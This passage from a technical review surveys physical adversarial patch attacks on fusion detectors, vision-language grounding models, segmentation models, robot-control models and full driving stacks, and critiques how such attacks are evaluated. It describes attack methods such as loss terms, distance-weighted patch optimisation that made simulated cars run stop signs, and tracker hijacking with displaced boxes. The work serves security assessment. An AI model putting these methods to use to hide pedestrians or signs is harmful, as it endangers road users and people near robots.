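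The control patches were plain shapes of the same size and in the same places as the optimised ones. Circles succeeded in 15% of cases, and squares, rectangles and triangles in at most 6%, so the optimised outline accounts for most of the effect. Optimising the position as well raised the success rate to 83.3%. However, these shapes were made separately for each image, whereas a worn patch has one fixed outline.

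For the physical test, Wei and colleagues filmed a person for about 20 seconds in each condition. The table shows the share of roughly 200 frames in which both detectors, two versions of YOLOv3, missed the person:

| Condition | Both detectors missed the person |
|---|---|
| Indoors, standing, from the front at 4 m | 73.5% |
| Turned by 15° | 67.0% |
| Turned by 30° | 46.5% |
| At 6 m | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
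| Outdoors | 57.0% |

Each row comes from one short video, so the differences between neighbouring rows may mean little. The threshold of 0.7 is also high, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would probably fail less often. The filmed tests had no plain-shape control. The success rate was higher on a car, falling from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5 metres.

The two detectors worked separately, so the study doesn't show how the attack would affect a network with feature-level fusion. The study's success condition matches one kind of late fusion, in which the system reports a person if either detector finds one. A system that needs both detectors to agree would miss a person at least as often.

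Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, chose materials instead of an outline. Their patch resembles a dartboard, with a material from a list of 26 in each cell. The list gives each material's colour and its emissivity $\epsilon$, which determines how much heat radiation a surface emits at temperature $T$:

$$j = \epsilon\sigma T^4$$

Two dark materials can look alike to an ordinary camera and very different in infrared. Huang and colleagues argue that the infrared pattern remains stable from day to night because a change in temperature multiplies every cell's emission by the same factor.

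Their formula for drawing the patch leaves out reflection, which they consider secondary in typical driving conditions, but reflection can greatly change the contrast between cells. An opaque surface reflects a share $1-\epsilon$ of the heat radiation that reaches it, so poor emitters reflect more. For two cells at 300 kelvin (27 °C) with emissivities of 0.25 and 0.85, in surroundings at 290 kelvin, the second is 3.4 times as bright as the first if only emission is counted. With reflection included, it is only about 8% brighter. Under a clear, cold sky the contrast would be larger, but it would depend on the weather and on which way the patch faces.

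Only a physical trial can show which case is typical, and *MEC-Patch* reports none. Its success rates are 64.1% to 86.1% for patches drawn into photographs and 53.5% to 59.0% in simulated scenes. Random patches reached at most 16.5% in the photographs and 1.4% in the simulated scenes.

It is also unclear what these rates measure. Huang and colleagues describe a detector that receives both images, but they test standard single-image detectors such as YOLOv5 without explaining how they combined the two outputs. In one experiment, the patch fooled YOLOv5 in 64.2% of visible images and 76.8% of infrared ones. It therefore can't have fooled YOLOv5 in both images of a pair more than 64.2% of the time, yet the main results for YOLOv5 range from 72.0% to 86.1%. The main results must either come from different data or use a looser condition than Wei and colleagues' rates, so the two sets of rates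 aren't comparable.

Relying on infrared alone does not prevent patch attacks. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) optimised a single pattern of wearable cold patches for use on different people, and reported a 92.59% success rate against infrared pedestrian detectors in physical tests.

### Comparing each sensor with the fused system

None of these studies includes every comparison needed to judge whether fusion helps. For a camera and LiDAR, an assessor should run the following tests on the same scenes:

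| Test | Camera | LiDAR | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | Clean, then attacked | Not used | Whether the patch is strong enough to be a fair test |
| LiDAR alone | Not used | Clean, then attacked | What the system could achieve without a camera |
| Fused, clean | Clean | Clean | The normal benefit of fusion |
| Fused, camera attacked | Attacked | Clean | Whether LiDAR makes up for the damaged image |
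| Fused, LiDAR attacked | Clean | Attacked | Whether the camera makes up for damaged LiDAR data |
| Fused, both attacked | Attacked | Attacked | The worst case within the scope |

Each test with an adversarial patch needs a matching test with a control patch. When the attack targets both sensors, the assessor should use one physical object that affects both, as Wei and colleagues did, because two separately optimised digital perturbations might require the same surface to have incompatible physical properties.

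"LiDAR alone" can mean a network trained without a camera, or the fused network given a blank image. The network trained without a camera is the right benchmark for deciding whether the camera is worth having. The blank image shows how much the fused network depends on its camera. If the fused network finds the pedestrian with a blank image but misses her with a patched one, the corrupted camera features are overriding correct LiDAR data, as in the made-up example. Checks for disagreement between sensors might help in that case.

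If the attacked fused system does worse than LiDAR alone, fusion has become a liability. Cheng and colleagues' numbers allow a rough calculation for the patch on the road. They quote scores for LiDAR-only and fused versions on nuScenes as a whole, but give attacked scores for just one scene. The estimate below assumes that LiDAR alone would achieve the same share of the fused score in that scene as in the whole collection:

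| | BEVFusion-PKU | BEVFusion-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone, whole collection | 64.9% | 57.6% |
| Fused, whole collection | 67.9% | 66.4% |
| LiDAR alone as a share of fused | 96% | 87% |
| Fused and clean, test scene | 82.4% | 88.6% |
| LiDAR alone, test scene (estimate) | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Fused with the camera attacked, test scene | 35.3% | 55.3% |

With the patch on the road, BEVFusion-PKU scores about 43 points lower than LiDAR alone probably would, and BEVFusion-MIT about 22 points lower. The LiDAR-only estimate rests on a crude assumption, but BEVFusion-PKU would still do worse than LiDAR alone unless LiDAR alone scored below 35.3% in this scene, less than half the estimate.

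The car may still be better off with its cameras. In the clean scene, fusion adds an estimated 3.6 points for BEVFusion-PKU. Fusion would still improve the average score over many scenes if fewer than about 8% of them contained such a patch, but the attacker chooses where to put the patch.

The same calculation gives DeepInteraction 79.9% for LiDAR alone and 80.8% for the attacked fused network, so fusion still does slightly better than LiDAR alone under the road patch. But the patch on the car reduced DeepInteraction's score for that car from 0.658 to 0.110, while its mAP for the other objects stayed the same. The assessor therefore has to repeat the comparison for the object the attacker wants to hide. Cheng and colleagues don't report how well LiDAR alone would have detected that car.

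## Systems that combine vision with language or robot action

An ordinary detector can report only a fixed set of classes, whereas a grounding vision-language model locates whatever a phrase describes. Compact grounding models can run directly on a robot or camera. A patch can change the image features that the model matches with the user's words, but not the words themselves.

### A box written as text

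These models write their answers one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a few digits. When a user asks a model to locate a pedestrian, the answer may be [412, 300, 468, 720], which gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One wrong digit can ruin the result. If 468 became 868, the box would be about eight times as wide and its IoU with the pedestrian would fall to 0.12.

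Such an answer often has no confidence score, so an evaluator can't rank the boxes to calculate AP. If a model returns 100 boxes for 100 pedestrians and 80 are correct, its precision and recall are both 80%, which gives one point instead of a curve. An evaluator could rank the boxes by the probability of their tokens, but a model can assign high probability to the coordinates of a misplaced box.

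Liang and colleagues avoided the problem in their comparison of eleven models by checking every model's answer for a box that overlapped the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. They counted an answer that didn't form a valid box as a failure.

### One test for eleven models

Liang and colleagues compared three detectors with fixed class lists, three open-vocabulary detectors (which match image regions to a phrase) and five vision-language models with 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters. They optimised a separate patch for each model with white-box access. They used 1,324 photographs from three collections, and each photograph showed exactly one person.

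The software placed the patch in the centre of the person and made its side half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. On a box of 40 by 100 pixels, the patch would measure 20 by 20 and cover 10% of the area. Optimisation ran through the photographs 500 times, with random rotations of up to 20 degrees and brightness changes of up to 10%. To the usual terms for printable colours and smoothness, the researchers added an attack term suited to each kind of model:

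$$L_s = \begin{cases} \max_k z_k & \text{detector with a fixed class list} \\ \max_k \text{sim}(r_k, t) & \text{open-vocabulary detector} \\ \log p(b \mid q) & \text{vision-language model} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_k$ is the person score of candidate box $k$, and $\text{sim}(r_k,t)$ is the similarity between image region $r_k$ and the phrase $t$. The last line contains the probability that the model, given prompt $q$, outputs the token $b$ that opens the box.

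The test used 331 other photographs from the same collections. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) again covers only the control set, the photographs in which the model located the person behind a grey square. Liang and colleagues divided the failures into three types:

- **Omission:** the model returns no valid box.
- **Substitution:** the box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch.
- **Displacement:** the box matches neither the person nor the patch.

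This table shows each type as a percentage of the images in the control set:

| Model | What produces a box | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Score above threshold | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | Score above threshold | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Score above threshold | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| YOLO-World | Match with phrase | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
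| GDINO-Tiny | Match with phrase | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| GDINO-Base | Match with phrase | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | Opening token | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Opening token | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Free text | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Free text | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Free text | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |

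The rates range from 18.2% to 78.3% for the six detectors and from 9.2% to 57.7% for the five vision-language models. These ranges overlap, so replacing a detector with a vision-language model could make a system either more or less vulnerable.

How a model fails depends largely on how it produces a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma output a special token before the coordinates, so a patch that suppresses this token removes the whole box. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always output some, so a patch can usually only move the box.

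The free-text models may therefore have low failure rates partly because the attack did not suit them. Liang and colleagues tried to make the models less likely to output a box, but an attack that pushed the box's coordinates away from the person might do more damage. MiniCPM's rate of 9.2% also seems too low, since the same patch caused failures in 19.7%, 30.1% and 42.7% of images when the researchers reworded the request. But rewording lowered InternVL3's rate from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%, and LFM2.5's from 14.3% to at most 2.3%.

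An assessor should therefore test several wordings of the prompt and report the worst result. The assessor also has to rebuild the control set for each wording, because a new wording can cause failures even without a patch.

### When a wrong box is worse than none

Liang and colleagues consider substitution and displacement more dangerous than omission, because the rest of the system receives a well-formed box and may not detect the error. Substitution can also distort distance estimates. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall stands 20 metres from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The correct box is 170 pixels tall, but if the model instead returns a box around a 25 cm patch, the box is 25 pixels tall. Software that estimates distance from a person's height would put that person 136 metres away.

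A system can detect that its model has missed an object only if it has other information that the object should be there. A robot instructed to fetch a mug can stop and ask when the model returns nothing, but a car checking for pedestrians can't distinguish a missed pedestrian from an empty road. An intruder alarm that reacts to any bounding box still goes off if a patch displaces the box, but not if the patch removes it.

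Displacement also covers errors of very different sizes. A box around only the upper part of a pedestrian can count as displaced, just like a box on the other side of the street. The assessor should report the overlap or the distance between box and person, since the label "displaced" alone doesn't show whether a car would still brake.

### How the failures changed on street images

Liang and colleagues then tested the same patches on 999 daytime street photographs from the Waymo data set. Several models that had mostly returned nothing now returned wrong boxes. In this table, "wrong box" combines substitution and displacement:

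| Model | No box, original test | Wrong box, original test | No box, Waymo | Wrong box, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| GDINO-Base | 29.9% | 25.0% | 1.4% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 53.4% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 39.7% |

InternVL3's cASR fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but its rate of wrong boxes rose from 1.0% to 30.8%. A system that relied on empty answers as warnings would have become less safe. PaliGemma changed less, since more than half of its remaining failures were still omissions.

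Like MiniCPM's, InternVL3's Waymo result is based on a small control set, and the model's answers also seem unstable. It located the person in about 276 of the 999 photographs without a patch, but in 305 with the grey patch. A harmless grey patch shouldn't help the model locate people, so part of the 35.4% may be unrelated to the adversarial pattern.

Differences in image resolution complicate the comparison between model families. The vision-language models received images of 448 by 448 pixels and the detectors 640 by 640. If a street photograph is 2,048 pixels wide, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide shrinks to about 9 pixels at the lower resolution and 12.5 at the higher. The vision-language models therefore had less detail of both the pedestrian and the patch, which is half as wide.

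The study's title refers to physical robustness, but the researchers pasted every patch into the photographs digitally. All the attacks were white-box, and no photograph contained a second person for the model to locate instead. The results are good evidence that vision-language models can fail under patch attacks and that the failure types differ, but they don't show how often a printed patch would succeed on a busy street.

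### Segmentation from a prompt

Promptable segmentation models return an object's outline instead of a box. The best known is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever the user marks with a click or a box. Its successor SAM3 also accepts a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object.

Published tests of patches against promptable or open-vocabulary segmentation are hard to find. Most attacks on SAM instead make faint digital changes to the image. *Attack-SAM* (2023) removed the model's outlines this way, and *Segment (Almost) Nothing* (2023) found that changing pixel values by at most 1 on a 0–255 scale considerably altered most results. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) disrupted segmentation inside a region chosen by the attacker, but did not establish the attack's real-world effect.

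In the most relevant recent study, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimised a single faint perturbation to add to any video frame. With text prompts, it lowered the average mIoU of SAM3 and two related models from 70.2% to 4.6%. On another set of videos, the average fell from 62.9% to 15.8% with click prompts and from 65.9% to 27.3% with box prompts. A box already marks the object's location, which probably makes the model harder to attack.

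SAM3 scores whether the described object is in the frame, and the attack lowers that score. This resembles the suppression of the opening token in InternVL3. A printed patch might exploit the same weakness, but perturbing every pixel gives an attacker far more control than a patch does.

For each object, Zhou and colleagues generated several phrasings of the prompt and optimised against the one that produced the highest presence score, because it was the hardest to defeat. An assessor could optimise a patch the same way and keep other phrasings for the test. The study's three failure types also apply to patch tests, where the outline can be missing, lie on the patch or lie somewhere else.

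### Patches in a robot's workspace

OpenVLA, the usual target in studies of vision-language-action models, outputs seven values for each small movement of a robot arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides each value's range into 256 steps and chooses one, much as a language model chooses the next word. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that moving to a neighbouring step changes the action by only about 0.007. A patch could therefore change every choice by one step and still hardly affect the robot.

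They therefore used two measures. The task failure rate is the share of attempts that the robot doesn't complete. The normalised action discrepancy (NAD) measures how far the individual movements deviate:

$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{|a_i - a_i^{*}|}{d_i^{\max}}$$

For each of the $I$ values considered, $a_i$ is the output with the patch, $a_i^{*}$ is the correct value and $d_i^{\max}$ is the largest error that the arm's range allows. If the correct sideways movement is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, the largest possible error is 1.2. A patch that changes the output to −0.4 causes an error of 0.6, which gives an NAD of 0.5. Wang and colleagues report task failure rates of up to 100% in simulation and 43% in physical trials.

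Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, included a harmless patch in their simulated tests. Its effect was far from negligible, as these task failure rates show:

| Patch | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Harmless | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Earlier attack, adapted to black-box access | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Han and colleagues, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| Han and colleagues, white-box | 100% | 100% |

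The earlier attack made OpenVLA fail in 42.3% of attempts, only 2.8 points more than the harmless patch. The new black-box patch has an attack gain of 46.5 points. In Lu, Yu and colleagues' *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by only about 5 points. Lu and colleagues placed the patch where it didn't cover any objects, which may explain the smaller effect. For every group of tasks, the two papers report the same results without a patch, so those figures probably come from a common source.

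Lu and colleagues mainly studied whether patches transfer between models. They optimised a patch covering 5% of the image on OpenVLA, then tested it on other models. The success rate of a close relative of OpenVLA fell from 98.25% to 5.75%, while that of π0, which has a different architecture and training, fell only from 92% to 86%. Random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about as much as the patch lowered π0's, so without a control patch, the 6-point fall is weak evidence that the pattern itself transferred to π0.

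Readers also need to check what these papers mean by "physical". Lu and colleagues and Han and colleagues use the word for patches optimised on a model trained with real-world recordings, even though they tested those patches in a simulator.

The most informative trial on a real robot comes from a different team with similar names, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their attacker sees only the first frames of a task (40 by default) and has to make one patch that works for the rest. They printed an 18 by 18 cm patch, mounted it facing the overhead camera and ran OpenVLA 50 times per condition:

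| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

Drops of 60 and 50 points, with 50 attempts each, are too large to plausibly be due to chance. However, the trial had no control patch, and in simulation a harmless patch can also make a robot fail more often.

The other physical trials were smaller. Lu and colleagues attacked three tasks three times each, and all nine attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate is at least 72% at 95% confidence. Han and colleagues tested a robot arm as it put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they showed it the printed patch, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. Repeating the test with a plain card would show whether the arm reacted to the pattern or to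 any new object in view.

### What a failed task says about perception

A robot that fails to pick up a bowl may have lost track of the bowl, or it may have located it correctly and then moved badly. The task failure rate does not distinguish between these causes, or between an arm that stands still and one that hits a person.

NAD gives more detail about the movement but not about its cause. An error that would be harmless while the arm crosses empty space may make the task fail if it occurs as the gripper closes. Small errors can also accumulate, or the robot can correct them. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found short, tightly constrained tasks harder to disrupt because the arm could recover before the end.

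That study adds a score for delay. A failed task scores 1, and a completed task scores between 0 and 1 depending on how much extra time it took. If the robot normally needs 120 steps, has a limit of 220 and takes 170 with the patch, the score is 50/101, or about 0.5. The score includes delays that a yes-or-no result would miss, but a high average can come from either many failures or many slow successes, so the assessor should also report the failure rate and the delay in completed tasks separately.

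Wang and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image received the most attention for nouns in the instruction, such as "bowl". Attention is an internal weighting that the model uses to combine words and image regions. With the patch, the peak in attention often moved away from the named object. They treat this shift as a proxy for a change in grounding and don't claim that it caused the failure.

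An attacker may not need to disrupt the model's perception of an object to control the robot. Han and colleagues optimised their patch to produce a chosen action, such as standing still, across many scenes and instructions. They measured the share of steps in which the robot took that action and called it "attack precision" (AP), which is unrelated to average precision. A high value shows that the patch controls the arm, but the model might still be able to locate the object.

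A test with two objects could help show whether an adversarial patch makes the model confuse objects or overrides the instruction. The assessor places a red and a blue cup within the arm's reach and asks for each in turn, with the adversarial patch and with a control patch. If the arm reaches smoothly for the wrong cup, the model has probably confused the objects. If it makes the same movement whichever cup the assessor names, the patch is probably overriding the instruction.

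## From model errors to the behaviour of the whole system

The detector's output passes through a tracker, a planner that uses the tracks to choose a path and speed, and a controller that turns the plan into steering and braking. A detection error, such as a missed pedestrian, causes an accident only if it gets through all these stages and lasts until the car is too close to stop.

### Tracking and braking distance

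Most trackers predict where each object will be in the next frame and match new boxes to the predictions by overlap. They usually predict with a Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from noisy measurements. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes two settings that make trackers tolerant of detection errors. A tracker starts a track only after $H$ consecutive detections and deletes it only after $R$ frames without a match. The paper cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for $H$ and 2 seconds for $R$, which are 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

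With these settings, an attack that only removes boxes has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. Even at a success rate of 98% per frame, the probability of succeeding in all of any given 60 frames is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, if frames are independent. The 69-frame gap that Cao and colleagues measured at close range would be just long enough. Other trackers drop objects sooner. In a worked example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash.

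An attacker who can move a box needs to alter far fewer frames than one who can only remove it. Jia and colleagues removed a car's box and created a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matched the false box to the car's track and estimated that the car was moving sideways. When the true box returned, it was too far from the predicted position to match, so the old track continued in the wrong direction and the tracker didn't immediately start a new one for the real car. With three attacked frames, this succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only removed boxes. Jia and colleagues optimised the pattern separately for each frame, whereas a printed patch can't change between frames. Even so, an assessor should feed displaced boxes into the tracker instead of counting only missing ones, because a few displaced boxes can send a track in the wrong direction.

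The car's speed determines how early the planner needs a track. Excluding reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h), 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker has found a stop sign by the time the car is that far from it, the car can stop even if the detector missed the sign in every earlier frame.

### Five attacks that never made the car run a stop sign

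In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published stop-sign attacks work against a complete driving system. They chose RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues, and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. Since no code was available, they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB from images its authors supplied. Their version of RP2 had a success rate of 61.0% under the original test conditions, close to the published 63.5%.

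The researchers put full-size printed signs at the roadside and filmed them with a phone moving along the driving lane, from 45 metres to 4 metres away. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, which a car doesn't do. They divided the distance into nine bands and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 video frames.

The SVL driving simulator then supplied correct detections of a stop sign, and the software randomly deleted them at the measured miss rates. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in a band, each detection in that band had a 60% chance of deletion. The remaining detections went to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's driving software Apollo, and standard controllers for speed and steering. For each attack, the simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

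RP2 hid the sign from YOLO v2 with an average success rate of 71.2%. FTE reached 53.3% on YOLO v3 and 41.0% on YOLO v5, while SIB reached 53.1% on YOLO v3 but only 5.2% on Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues report that the car did not cross the stop line in any of these tests.

### Where the misses occurred

The averages give every distance band equal weight, including bands in which the detector can't find an ordinary sign. This table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

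| Distance | YOLO v2, ordinary sign | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v5, FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 8.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 11.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 51.6% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 96.1% |
| 35–45 m (two bands) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of nine bands | 66.4% | 71.2% | 41.0% |

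YOLO v2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time by the same measure, so the attack raised the miss rate by only 4.8 percentage points. All of the increase came from within 10 metres, where a car at 25 mph should already be braking. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

The attacks on newer detectors also had little effect at the distances that mattered. At 35 mph, the car has to start braking at about 20 metres. YOLO v5 still detected the attacked sign in 88.2% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, so the tracker was already tracking it before the car had to brake. In Wang and colleagues' example of the SIB attack on YOLO v3 at 30 mph, the detection rate just before the braking point was 90.4%.

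The main results list no violations with ordinary signs at any speed, but this probably holds in fewer cases than it seems. A later comparison includes only cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. It leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, so the car presumably ran some ordinary signs in those cases. This would be unsurprising for YOLO v2 at 35 mph, since it detected nothing beyond 20 metres.

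### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, which changes how attackers optimise the patch. Earlier attacks used EOT with every sign size equally likely. But at constant speed, a car records many more images of a small, distant sign than of a large, close one. Since a sign's width $s$ in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance, the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$. For example, the sign takes about four times as many frames to grow from 30 to 31 pixels as from 60 to 61.

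SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions. It also uses only sizes that correspond to distances between the point where the detector first finds an ordinary sign and the point where the car has to brake. The patch then doesn't have to work at distances where its success would make no difference.

The table compares the original and redesigned attacks in the distance band just before braking. The car never crossed the stop line under the original attacks.

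| Attack and speed | Band before braking | Missed, original | Missed, redesigned | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 23.8% | 88.0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 0% | 34.7% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, 30 mph | 15–20 m | 12.7% | 94.0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 25 mph | 10–15 m | 0% | 42.1% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 30 mph | 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% | 80% |
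| FTE on YOLO v5, 35 mph | 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% | 100% |

The violation rate rose from zero to 72% on average. Changing only the proportions raised it to 20%, and changing only the range to 28%. The result in the fourth row required an extra smoothness term in the loss, because the redesigned attack still failed without it.

Two more experiments qualify the claim that the original attacks have no effect on the whole system. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking increases the stopping distance to about 36 metres, where the attack works much better. Wang and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary sign would cause violations in these settings.

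The other experiment used an existing adversarial T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. The original shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%. These tests had no plain-shirt control either, so the 47% may include runs in which the detector would have found the pedestrian too late anyway.

### Misses that come in runs

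Random deletion makes misses independent across frames. At a miss rate of 60%, the probability of missing ten given frames in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. But if the detector misses the sign throughout 60% of approaches and finds it throughout the rest, that probability is 60%.

Real misses tend to occur together because their causes, such as a printed patch, persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and treats independent misses as a special case.

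Independent deletion can make an attack look too weak or too strong. Once a track exists, it produces too few of the long gaps that make the tracker drop the object. This could have hidden some violations from the original attacks, though probably not many. If the miss rate is even across a band, the probability of missing the whole band can't exceed that rate, which was at most 24% in the cases in the last table.

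Apollo's tracker requires four consecutive detections to create a track. Until then, scattered misses help the attacker because each one resets the count. At the fifth row's miss rate of 47.2%, the probability of detection in four given consecutive frames is 0.528⁴, or 8%, if frames are independent, but it could be as high as 53% if misses and detections each come in long runs. The violation rate of 80% may therefore be too high.

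The small number of runs adds further uncertainty, since ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. All ten used detection rates from the same printed sign and the same videos, so more simulated runs would not show how a different print or street would affect the result.

An assessor can preserve the pattern of misses by replaying recorded detections in their original order, but the recording has to match the car's speed. At 30 frames per second, 400 frames take 13 seconds to film, whereas a car at 30 mph crosses a 5-metre band in 0.37 seconds, or about 11 frames. The assessor should therefore choose frames by distance or, preferably, film several complete approaches at driving speed, which also captures motion blur.

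### Patched signs in front of commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, the group behind the stop-sign study, tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They used the same three attacks to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They optimised the patches on YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN because the cars' own models are secret.

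Of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both by hiding a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers.

The low rate doesn't establish that the other combinations are safe. If an attack fails in all three trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the system had far more time than usual to find each sign. The researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the driver's display and didn't measure braking.

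They also found that some cars keep signs in memory for much longer than an ordinary tracker does. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign after 60 seconds. A hiding attack on such a car has to work whenever the system could memorise the sign, while a creating attack needs to work only once.

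Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds, and SysAA how often a creating ("appearing") attack does. Here $f_i$ is the attack's success rate per frame in distance band $i$, $n$ is the number of bands, $d$ the detection distance, $v$ the car's speed and $t$ the time the system needs to memorise a sign. If $d$ is 30 metres, $v$ is 15 m/s and $t$ is half a second, the system has four opportunities to memorise the sign. A hiding attack with an 80% success rate in every band then succeeds in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of approaches. A creating attack with a success rate of only 20% in every band succeeds in 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of approaches.

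For RP2 on YOLO v2, the average per-frame rate over 30 metres is 56.8%, but SysHA is 6.6%. Distances at which the detector can't detect any sign don't inflate SysHA, because multiplying by a success rate of 100% changes nothing. However, the formula assumes that the opportunities are independent. If each attack either worked or failed for a whole approach, the example would give 80% for hiding and 20% for creating.

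Memory alone doesn't explain why most attacks failed on the real cars. All six attacks on the one car without long-term memory failed, and the only car on which any attack succeeded did remember signs. Poor transfer to unknown models is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Errors that need time or the right situation

An attack that creates a false object also has to persist, even if the car has no such memory. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a false stop sign in a flower pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts and tested it in CARLA on a complete driving agent. A single pedestrian wearing the pattern never made the car stop in ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of a larger pattern, the car drove past them if they stood still, but stopped in up to half of the runs if they walked along with it, which kept the pattern in view for longer.

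Altering attacks can also have effects that a test of single frames would miss. In a demonstration on nuScenes recordings, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's track and started a new one, which was too short for the system to predict the car's movement. The researchers changed the labels in software, and nobody has yet shown that a printed patch can do this. But an assessor should record label changes between frames, even if the automated vehicle would brake for either label.

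Their review also warns against test systems that are too simple. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and doesn't predict movement for some slow objects, which can stop an error that would spread in a simplified test. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation they reviewed, only four were tested with sensor fusion.

### Measures for the complete system

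A report on a driving system should include at least these measures, for each speed and for the ordinary scene, the control patch and the adversarial patch:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Rule violations | Share of runs in which the car breaks a stated rule, such as crossing the stop line |
| Collisions | Share of runs with contact, together with the speed at impact |
| Stopping margin | Distance left to the stop line or pedestrian when the car stops, negative if it has gone past |
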